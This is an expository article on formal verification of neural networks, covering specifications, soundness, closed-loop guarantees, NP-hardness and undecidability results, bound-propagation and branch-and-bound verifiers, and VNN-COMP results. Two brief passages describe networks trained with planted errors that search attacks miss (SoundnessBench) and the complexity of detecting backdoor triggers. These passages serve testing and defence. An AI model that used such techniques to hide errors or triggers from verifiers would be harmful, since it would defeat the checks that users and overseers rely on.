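# Depth and breadth in the formal verification of neural networks: what can be proved over input regions and time horizons

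## What does it mean to certify a learned system, and how can a proof be deep or broad?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to hand-written software and computer chips for decades. Neural networks pose a different problem because nobody writes their rules. Training adjusts many numerical weights until the network does well on a collection of examples, but this doesn't establish what the network will do on other inputs. That uncertainty matters a good deal when a network steers an aircraft or sets the dose of a drug. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have therefore built neural network verifiers, which take a trained network and a requirement and try to prove that the network meets it. The field has held a yearly competition since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification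 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by the latest round's organisers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still calls neural network verification an open problem.

### The verification question

A trained network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. The simplest kind alternates two operations. The first computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. The second, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The ReLUs let the network represent complicated behaviour, but they also make it hard to analyse. Without them, the layers would be equivalent to a single set of weighted sums.

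A specification has two parts, which Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call the precondition and the postcondition: which inputs count, and what must be true of the output. Write f for the network, X for the set of inputs that count (the input region) and ψ for the condition on the output. The verification question is then whether

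∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

or in words, whether the condition holds for the network's output on every input in the region. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, verifiers turn the question round and look for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails. To prove that there is none is to prove the specification.

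*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, that is small enough to verify by hand. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, and let the specification require an output of at most 4. As x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1. Applying the ReLU gives a range from 0 to 1, and adding 3 shifts it to 3 to 4. This proves that the specification holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in X without running the function on any of them.

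If we tighten the requirement to f(x) < 3.95 and test it at ten evenly spaced points from 0.05 to 0.95, the highest output is 3.9, so every test passes. But every x from 0.975 to 1 violates the requirement. The tests miss this because each one checks only a single input. A finer grid would have caught the failure, but grids are infeasible in higher dimensions. With ten brightness levels for each pixel, a 28-by-28 image has 10^784 possible combinations.

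Testers can search more cleverly, for instance by following the network's gradients towards inputs on which it errs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built cases that defeat this kind of search. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and robust answers nearly everywhere else, then discarded every planted error that a strong attack could find. This left 206 counterexamples, so a tester relying on the attack would have found no errors on 206 false specifications. Because the researchers planted these errors, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training hides errors this well, but it shows that a failed search is weak grounds for calling a network safe.

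Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other specification. It requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a set distance of one chosen input. If x₀ is a photograph that the network correctly labels "car", local robustness at distance ε requires the label "car" for every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. This region holds infinitely many images, but all of them are near-copies of one photograph. Certifying a thousand test photographs covers only the thousand regions around them.

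### Soundness and completeness

A verifier returns "proved", "violated" (with a counterexample), or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false specification. In the toy example, the specification f(x) < 3.95 is false, so a sound verifier can return only "violated" or "unknown".

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves the specification in every problem it accepts. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows why. The example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum, y₁ = x₁ + x₂, and their difference, y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The next layer adds these two, giving z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that carries forward only a range for each quantity (the crudest form of bound propagation) computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore a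 range of −4 to 4 for z. That range is an over-approximation, since it contains every possible value of z and many impossible ones. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" for the specification z ≤ 3, even though the specification is true.

The competition's scoring penalizes an unsound answer much more than an inconclusive one. A correct verdict scores 10 points, "unknown" scores none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. Wrong verdicts occur because a sound algorithm can have a faulty implementation. Zhou and colleagues recount that in 2023 Marabou's team reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of image networks, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of the way the verifier used an external solver. The planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

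Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users have to trust a verdict of "proved" unless the verifier also produces a proof that a second program can check. When two tools disagree, the organisers therefore require the one that reports a violation to justify its result.

Even that check is inexact, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. An input very close to the boundary can therefore pass in theory and fail on a particular machine. Under the 2026 rules, Ladner and colleagues accepted a counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof only if it broke the specification with no allowance for rounding. If the violation appeared only with an allowance of 0.0001 on the output, the tool that found it kept its points, but the other tool's proof stood. A certificate based on exact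 arithmetic strictly applies only to an idealised network that differs very slightly from the deployed one.

### One decision or many

The specifications so far belong to open-loop verification, which checks the network alone, for a single output. A typical question is whether a steering network outputs a turn of less than five degrees for every sensor reading in some range.

Closed-loop verification studies the network together with the system it controls, for example to check whether a car stays in its lane. Each output helps determine the next input. If π is the controller and F describes how the car moves, the state x(t) after t steps obeys x(t+1) = F(x(t), π(x(t))). The horizon is the number of steps or the length of time that the guarantee covers. At ten decisions a second, a horizon of 10 steps is one second of driving. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026)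 defines safety in this setting by two conditions. The system must reach a goal within the horizon from every allowed starting state, and at each step it must avoid the states marked as unsafe for that step.

An open-loop proof does not by itself establish a closed-loop property. For example, a long sequence of steering commands can take a car off the road even if each command is within its permitted range.

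### Breadth and depth

Two proofs about the same controller can differ in breadth and depth. A proof's breadth is the size of the set of inputs or starting states, and the length of time, for which its guarantee holds. Its depth is how closely it follows what the controller computes, as measured by how exact its bounds are, how many cases it separates and how many steps it traces. In the example of the sum and the difference, a proof that accounts for the dependence of both y₁ and y₂ on x₁ is deeper than one that keeps two separate ranges, and it gives the true range of z. Doubling ε in a robustness specification adds breadth.

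These are working definitions, since the literature has no fixed usage. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), "verification depth" is the number of successive decisions that the verifier unrolls into one large problem. In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026), which is about ordinary software, a guarantee "up to depth b" covers runs in which no loop repeats more than b times. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) uses "certainty" and "scope" for a related tension, and Singh and colleagues write about a verifier's precision and the computation it requires. Machine learning at large uses "depth" for the number of layers in a network, which is separate from the depth of a proof, so even a three-layer network can have a very deep proof.

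*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) shows how depth and breadth compete in practice. The goal was a guarantee about the drone's flight with no time limit, but neither available tool could express it. Marabou cannot handle the differential equations that govern the flight, and CORA, which can, does not support unlimited time. The paper therefore takes on two partial tasks. The first leaves out the overall flight dynamics. The second includes them, but the aim was only to show that the drone, from a given range of starting positions, reaches a region around its target path within a fixed time.

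### Four guarantees for one controller

"The controller is safe" can therefore mean several things. For the lane-keeping controller, let U be the set of states in which the car has left its lane, s a single starting state, B a box of starting states (say, up to 20 centimetres off centre and up to two degrees off course), and D a probability distribution over starting states.

| Guarantee | With its quantifiers | What it leaves uncovered |
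|---|---|---|
| Safe from this state for 10 steps | x(0) = s ⇒ ∀t ∈ {0, …, 10}: x(t) ∉ U | Every other starting state, however close to s; everything after step 10 |
| Safe from every state in this box for 10 steps | ∀x(0) ∈ B, ∀t ∈ {0, …, 10}: x(t) ∉ U | Starting states outside B; everything after step 10 |
| Safe from every state in this box for ever | ∀x(0) ∈ B, ∀t ∈ {0, 1, 2, …}: x(t) ∉ U | Starting states outside B |
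| Safe for 10 steps with probability 0.999 under this distribution | Pr over x(0) ∼ D of [∀t ∈ {0, …, 10}: x(t) ∉ U] ≥ 0.999 | Up to one start in a thousand, with no indication which; other distributions; everything after step 10 |

If the model of the car is deterministic, one simulated run of ten steps is enough to check the guarantee for a single state s, so a verifier is hardly needed. If the car stays safe forever from every state in the box B, then it is also safe for ten steps from every state in B, including s if s lies in B.

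The probabilistic guarantee does not fit into this chain. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) aims for such a guarantee by training controllers to stay safe for a set number of steps with high probability over starting states drawn from a distribution. This kind of guarantee tolerates some failures, so it can never imply the one for the whole box. But if D ranges far beyond B, it also covers situations that the proof for the box does not. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that a strict logical guarantee over a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical one over a broad specification, and that the two cannot be ranked on a single scale. Which is more useful depends on where the car will start and how serious a failure would be.

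All four are also statements about a mathematical model of the car. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish the abstract guarantee, which holds for the model, from the operational guarantee, which holds for the deployed machine. The operational guarantee follows from the abstract one only if certain assumptions are true, for instance that the sensors are as accurate as they are in the model. In the 104 papers they surveyed, safety was the most common guarantee, though it often held only from stated starting conditions, as it does for the box B. Authors rarely stated their assumptions about the neural network itself.

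A proof that a system stays safe forever can rest on checking a single step from every state in a set. Suppose that the set, S, contains no unsafe states, and that from every state in S the controller's next decision leads back into S. A system that starts in S then never leaves it, and S is called an invariant set. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Vancomycert* to a network that doses an antibiotic. Their verifier checks that whenever the concentration of the drug in the blood is within the safe limit, the next dose does not push it over. Induction extends the result to any number of doses. The approach depends on finding a one-decision property that is both sufficient to guarantee safety and simple enough for a verifier to check, and Sirman and colleagues concede that not every system has one.

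## Why is it so costly to make a proof both deep and broad?

Once we fix whether each ReLU in a network passes its input on or outputs zero, only weighted sums remain, and linear programming, a standard technique, can check the specification quickly. An exact verifier could therefore check the combinations of these two cases one by one, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n of them. Ten ReLUs give up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the dedicated tools of the time could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. A more efficient verifier might skip most combinations, but there are strong reasons to doubt that any verifier can do so for every network.

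### Exact verification is NP-complete

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like n² or n³, rather than 2^n, where n is the size of the input. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would give one for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which Lance Fortnow calls the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). NP-completeness is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem is hard.

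Katz and colleagues showed that a verifier for ReLU networks could be made to solve 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and replace "not c" with 1 − c. For a clause with the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

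y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three entries are 0, then y = 0, and if at least one is 1, then y = 1. The last node adds the y values for all m clauses. A verifier trying to prove that this sum stays below m will find a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

This argument has a gap because a verifier's input region also contains values between 0 and 1. If every variable is 1/2, every clause sums to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by adding a guard, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), and requiring its output to lie between 0 and ε. But the guard outputs 0 at x = 1/2, which is within that range. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof, and the theorem stands. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*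 (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that needs no guard, because rounding an in-between input to 0s and 1s never lowers the network's output.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, while proving that none exists is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but no known proof system always gives a short proof when there is no counterexample, and most complexity theorists expect that none can. If they are right, some true specifications have only enormously long proofs, however good the verifier is at finding them.

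The problem stays hard even for shallow networks and small input regions. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to any input region with some volume, however small. A small region isn't automatically easy, because larger weights can fit the same complicated behaviour into it. For a given network, though, shrinking the region does help, because fewer ReLUs switch between active and inactive inside it.

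Soltanalian found that the hard cases don't depend on a delicate alignment of the weights that a little random noise would destroy. With noise of standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005) on every weight, the correct verdict for a network built from m clauses stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). So no complete verifier can run in polynomial time, averaged over the noise, for every starting network unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

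### How the number of cases grows with the number of inputs

A verifier can also divide the problem by cutting up the input region. Cutting the range of each of d inputs into k pieces splits the region into k^d boxes. The table uses an assumed verification time of one millisecond per box.

| Inputs (d) | Boxes with 10 pieces per input | Time | Boxes with 20 pieces per input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
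| 4 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 160,000 | 2.7 minutes |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 64,000,000 | 18 hours |
| 12 | 10^12 | 32 years | 4.1 × 10^15 | 130,000 years |

Crude bounds are more accurate on smaller boxes, so a verifier can gain depth by dividing the input region into more of them. It can also use fewer boxes and separate more ReLU cases in each. Branch and bound splits only the cases that are still undecided, which often takes much less computation than a uniform grid.

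In the worst case, though, the dependence on the number of inputs is unavoidable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible in this respect, even for networks with one hidden layer and only a few small weights per neuron. One of Soltanalian's checks illustrates such an enumeration on a network with 32 ReLUs in one hidden layer and three inputs ranging over a cube. Each ReLU switches along a flat plane, and the highest output must occur at a point where three planes meet, counting the six faces of the cube as planes too. There are 8,436 ways to choose three planes out of 38, so finding an exact answer takes little computation. With 12 inputs and the same 32 ReLUs, the equivalent count is about 558 billion.

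Breadth can also cover things other than inputs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied the search for a backdoor, a trigger pattern that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. Deciding whether some trigger works on every input in a set is one level above ordinary verification in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes, because it combines "some" with "every". Wurm also considered networks whose weights may drift within small ranges, for example because of faulty memory. A network without ReLUs is easy to verify when its weights are fixed, but if they can vary, the unknowns multiply one another, and verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

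### Narrow networks

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that even a network with a single input can be hard to verify if it has enough layers, although the grid arithmetic might suggest otherwise. The paper covers networks with one input between 0 and 1 and a fixed width, meaning the number of neurons in each hidden layer. At width 1, the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, and its graph has a manageable number of straight pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. At width 4, verification is NP-complete. Widths 2 and 3 remain open for inputs that range over the whole interval.

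The proof encodes a whole 3-SAT assignment as one number. Each variable becomes a base-4 digit, 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The network then extracts the digits one by one and checks the clauses. Binary digits would not work because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network's output is continuous. With only 1s and 3s, valid numbers lie between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, and the network can switch between the two digit values in the gap. Thirty variables give about a billion valid points on the interval, and the verifier may need to find the one that satisfies the formula.

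### The horizon

A closed-loop verifier can handle T decisions by joining T copies of the network into one long network. If each copy has 20 ReLUs, ten decisions involve 200 ReLUs and up to 2^200, or about 10^60, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (November 2026) worked out how the difficulty depends on the horizon alone. They repeatedly applied a width-4 network N that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, so that x(t+1) = N(x(t)). The reachability question is whether any starting state in one region ever leads to a state in a second region. If the second region is unsafe, showing that no starting state reaches it proves safety.

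How hard this is depends on how the time limit is written, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the question. Unary notation uses one mark per step, while binary uses far fewer digits. A year of driving at ten decisions a second is about 315 million steps, which takes 315 million marks in unary but 29 digits in binary.

- If the limit is in unary, reachability is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed starting state by simulating every step, and the number of steps is no greater than the length of the question.
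- If it is in binary, reachability is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time, and each extra binary digit doubles the number of steps that a simulation may need.
- With no limit, reachability is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every network, however long it runs.

Only the NP-complete case might have a polynomial-time algorithm, and it does only if P equals NP. NEXP-complete problems provably have none, and no algorithm can solve every instance of an undecidable problem, however fast the computer.

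The proof turns the network into a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of internal states. The first of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head, the second stores the internal state and the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space. The digits 1 and 3 again encode the tape, now standing for the symbols 0 and 1. For example, the tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. Multiplying by 4 gives 3 + 7/16. The whole part, 3, encodes the first symbol, 1, and 7/16 is 0.13 in base 4, which encodes the remaining tape. To move the head past the first symbol, the network adds 3 to the first number and divides by 4, which puts the symbol at the front of the left-hand tape.

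The fourth number tracks invalid inputs. Verifiers work on whole boxes of starting states, and nearly every point in a box contains the digit 0 or 2 somewhere, so it doesn't represent a tape. Such a point could reach the target region and produce a "yes" unrelated to the program. The network therefore checks each digit just before using it. It can't convert invalid points into valid ones beforehand, because a continuous function that maps every point of a box to a valid tape must map them all to the same tape. If the first number is 0.6, multiplying by 4 gives 2.4, which lies 0.4 inside the forbidden range from 2 to 3, so the fourth number rises from 0 to 0.4. It can never fall again, and the target region contains only states whose fourth number is 0.

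Researchers already knew that repeated networks can simulate computers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, includes an undecidability result for recurrent networks. The new result shows that four neurons per layer are enough, even with ordinary boxes as regions. In the undecidable case, the starting region can be a single point, so no general method can determine what happens to one state forever, although simulation can determine what happens to it over ten steps.

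This proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits. A computer that stores each of the four numbers in 64 bits has at most 2^256 possible states, so any run must eventually repeat, and the question becomes decidable in principle. But 2^256 is about 10^77, far too many states to check one by one.

### Can any method certify alignment?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from results like these, arguing that no verifier of AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time) all at once. The paper counts a system as aligned if it scores highly enough on some formally defined measure of its behaviour over all inputs. Any two of the three properties are possible together. An exact verifier is sound and complete but slow, and bound propagation is sound and fast but incomplete. A program that always outputs "aligned" is fast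 and complete, since it never rejects an aligned system, but unsound.

Agarwal's first theorem uses the NP-completeness of ReLU verification to show that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable if P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any program, the theorem uses the undecidability of program behaviour. The second theorem is that a tractable verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and that an aligned system and a misaligned one may agree on all of them.

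The example for the second theorem is a system that outputs 1 when its input x, between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give identical results for both. A sound verifier must not certify the second system, so with only these results it can't certify the first either. More tests narrow the gaps between tested inputs, but n tests always leave an untested interval at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned could lie inside it.

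This is correct for a verifier that learns only from running the system. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system, whose only parameter is θ. A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 and immediately return the right answer for infinitely many inputs. Agarwal also maintains that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP. This is wrong for ReLU networks and the linear specifications that Katz and colleagues considered, because a verifier that reads the weights could then settle every such question in polynomial time. The second theorem is about black-box testing, so it still matters for an outside auditor who can send inputs to a system but can't inspect it.

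Agarwal's experiment doesn't support the second theorem either, although Agarwal takes it as confirmation. It used a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, and the specification required an output of at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. Interval bound propagation, which works from the weights, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the specification may be false on the larger boxes. If it is true there, the bounds were too loose. An exact check would be easy, because the lowest output must lie where two of 36 lines cross (one line for each ReLU plus the four sides of the square), and there are only 630 pairs.

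The first theorem still holds, but it is no stronger than the NP-completeness result it relies on. It rules out a single verifier that is fast and exact for every network, and leaves open whether someone can certify a particular network.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, every fast and sound verifier fails to settle some specifications, but those specifications may only involve networks that nobody would train. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, despite 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, because their algorithm could ignore many ReLUs during the search. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem about noise doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

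The number of unstable ReLUs, those that can be either active or inactive within the input region, may be a better guide to how hard a particular problem is. If only 20 of 10,000 ReLUs are unstable, there are about a million combinations to consider instead of 2^10,000. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm say the number of unstable ReLUs governs the performance of complete solvers in practice, and they list a complexity analysis based on it as an open problem.

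The hardness results also apply only to verifiers that must settle every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that incomplete verifiers replace the exponential search with a polynomial-time approximation. This is often good enough when the network satisfies the specification with some margin. In the earlier example of the sum and the difference, the crude range of −4 to 4 couldn't prove that z ≤ 3, but it immediately proves that z ≤ 5.

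Designers can also choose networks that are easier to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests training methods that guarantee efficient verification, or architectures such as input-convex networks. The graph of an input-convex network curves only upwards, like a bowl, so standard optimisation can efficiently find its lowest output and prove that the output never drops below a threshold. For repeated networks, the Turing machine construction has to magnify small differences by a factor of 4 each time it shifts the tape. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks which never magnify differences would avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, though they haven't proved it. Even without such a restriction, an engineer needs an answer for only one controller, and a suitable invariant set can remove the need to trace an endless run.

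## How is a small region of inputs verified exactly?

Most complete verifiers start with a cheap over-approximation of the network's output and refine it only where it is too loose to settle the specification. α,β-CROWN, which has won the yearly competition every time since 2021, works this way. A function small enough to calculate by hand shows each stage:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5x, for x from −1 to 1

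The specification is g(x) ≥ −0.1. For positive x, ReLU(−x) is 0 and g(x) = 0.5x. For negative x, ReLU(x) is 0 and g(x) = −1.5x. The output therefore ranges from 0 to 1.5, so the specification holds. A network with thousands of ReLUs has too many cases to check by hand like this, so a verifier has to work from bounds.

### Intervals and lines

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper bound on each value through the network. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. In the example, both ReLUs give values between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their sum ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so the verdict is "unknown". An output of −0.5 would need x = 1 and ReLU(x) = 0 at the same time, which is impossible, but the intervals don't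 record that both terms depend on the same x.

A method called CROWN keeps x in the calculation by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never rises above its graph and one that never falls below it. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and a single line describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex shape containing this graph is the triangle with those three corners, and its top edge supplies the upper line:

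ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 works, because αz never exceeds ReLU(z).

In the example, the upper lines are 0.5(x + 1) for ReLU(x) and 0.5(1 − x) for ReLU(−x). Together they give g(x) ≤ 1 − 0.5x, which is at most 1.5, the true maximum. With lower slopes α₁ and α₂,

g(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x − 0.5x = (α₁ − α₂ − 0.5)x

and the lowest value of the right-hand side between −1 and 1 is −|α₁ − α₂ − 0.5|. If both slopes are 0, this is −0.5, no better than the intervals. If α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0, which proves the specification.

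For a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing ReLUs with lines until only one linear function of the inputs remains. The minimum of that function over a box is easy to compute, since each input takes whichever end of its range gives the lower value. CROWN fixes the slopes by a rule, while α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. In the example, the slopes start at 0 and each increase of 0.1 in α₁ raises the bound by 0.1, so four steps bring it to −0.1 and finish the proof. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, even if poor optimisation leaves it loose.

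### Splitting what remains undecided

In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave a gap because one line must cover the whole region, so the verifier divides the problem. In the example, splitting the input range at x = 0 makes both ReLUs stable in each half, so the lines are exact. The two halves give ranges of 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 1.5.

The same split is not enough for interval arithmetic, which still gives a lower bound of −0.5 between 0 and 1 because it bounds ReLU(x) and −0.5x independently. It needs at least three pieces, for instance with cuts at 0.2 and 0.6, whereas the optimised slopes needed no split.

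Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, with one case where an unstable ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Each case also restricts the inputs, and the bounds have to use that restriction. In the example, ReLU(x) is inactive only where x ≤ 0. Setting ReLU(x) to 0 and taking α₂ = 0 gives g(x) ≥ −0.5x. If the restriction is ignored, the minimum of this bound over the full range is −0.5, at x = 1, which is outside the inactive case. No other choice of α₂ improves that minimum.

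β-CROWN solves this by adding a term βx, with β ≥ 0. Wherever x ≤ 0, the term is zero or negative, so −0.5x + βx is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5 it equals 0 for every x, and the case is settled. The active case works the same way with the sign reversed. Because β-CROWN tunes β by gradient along with the slopes, it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of cases at once, according to Li and colleagues, who use the same tool to check stability conditions for controllers.

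The complete procedure is branch and bound. The verifier bounds a case, discards it if the lower bound meets the specification, and splits it otherwise. It stops when it finds a counterexample, when no cases are left, or when time runs out. The search must end because splitting every unstable ReLU leaves only linear functions. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially, which the problem's NP-completeness suggests is unavoidable.

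### SMT and mixed-integer methods

Two older exact methods use general-purpose solvers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a logical search over active and inactive ReLUs with linear programming. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The solver first ignores the ReLUs and looks for a counterexample that satisfies the linear constraints. If there is none, the specification is proved. If there is one and it also obeys the ReLUs, it is a real counterexample. Otherwise the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU active and one with it inactive, and repeats the process on each. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, also records combinations of ReLU states that have failed, so that it never explores them again.

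Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. If z is the ReLU's input and y its output, four linear constraints are enough:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding for smaller networks and computes l and u by bound propagation.

### What the tools can settle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost, and entrants had to fix their settings before seeing the final test problems. There were 16 regular benchmarks and nine in an extended track, and the time limits within each benchmark totalled at most six hours. The best tool on each regular benchmark received 100 points, and the others received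 a proportionate score. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4) and CORA (987.2).

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Region | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | Ranges of flight variables | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of one sentence | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
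| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Every value within 1/255 of one image | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Near-copies of one image | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | Near-copies of one image | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |

A problem counts as settled if the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. The image benchmarks are harder than a random sample of images because their designers removed problems that simple bound propagation could prove, along with most of those for which an attack found a counterexample. A result of 125 out of 200 therefore doesn't mean that verifiers fail on three-eighths of ordinary photographs.

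The certified regions are still extremely small. A distance of 1/255 lets each colour value in a standard image move by one brightness level, which is too small a change to notice. Each of the 3,072 values can go up, go down or stay the same, so the region contains about 10^1465 different images, but it fills only about one part in 10^6468 of the space of possible images. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether classifiers of indoor scenes can be certified against camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems. It also settled all 18 problems on an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of those regions allowed only one pixel to change.

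Network size is thus a poor guide to difficulty. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs. Of its 220 problems, α,β-CROWN left 49 undecided, and no other tool settled more than 35%. Yet three tools settled all 100 problems in a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, the construction used in the hardness proof. On a traffic-sign benchmark with a limit of eight minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 specifications and proved neither of the other two.

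The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. SuperSimple, which came ninth, was a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting anything.

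### Bounds from both sides, and more memory

When bound propagation returns "unknown", the user can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the bound is loose. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by bounding the worst-case (minimum) output from above as well as below. The output at any input in the region is an upper bound on the minimum. In the worked example, x = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.5 and x = 0 gives a tighter one of 0. The optimised slopes give a lower bound of 0, so the minimum is exactly 0.

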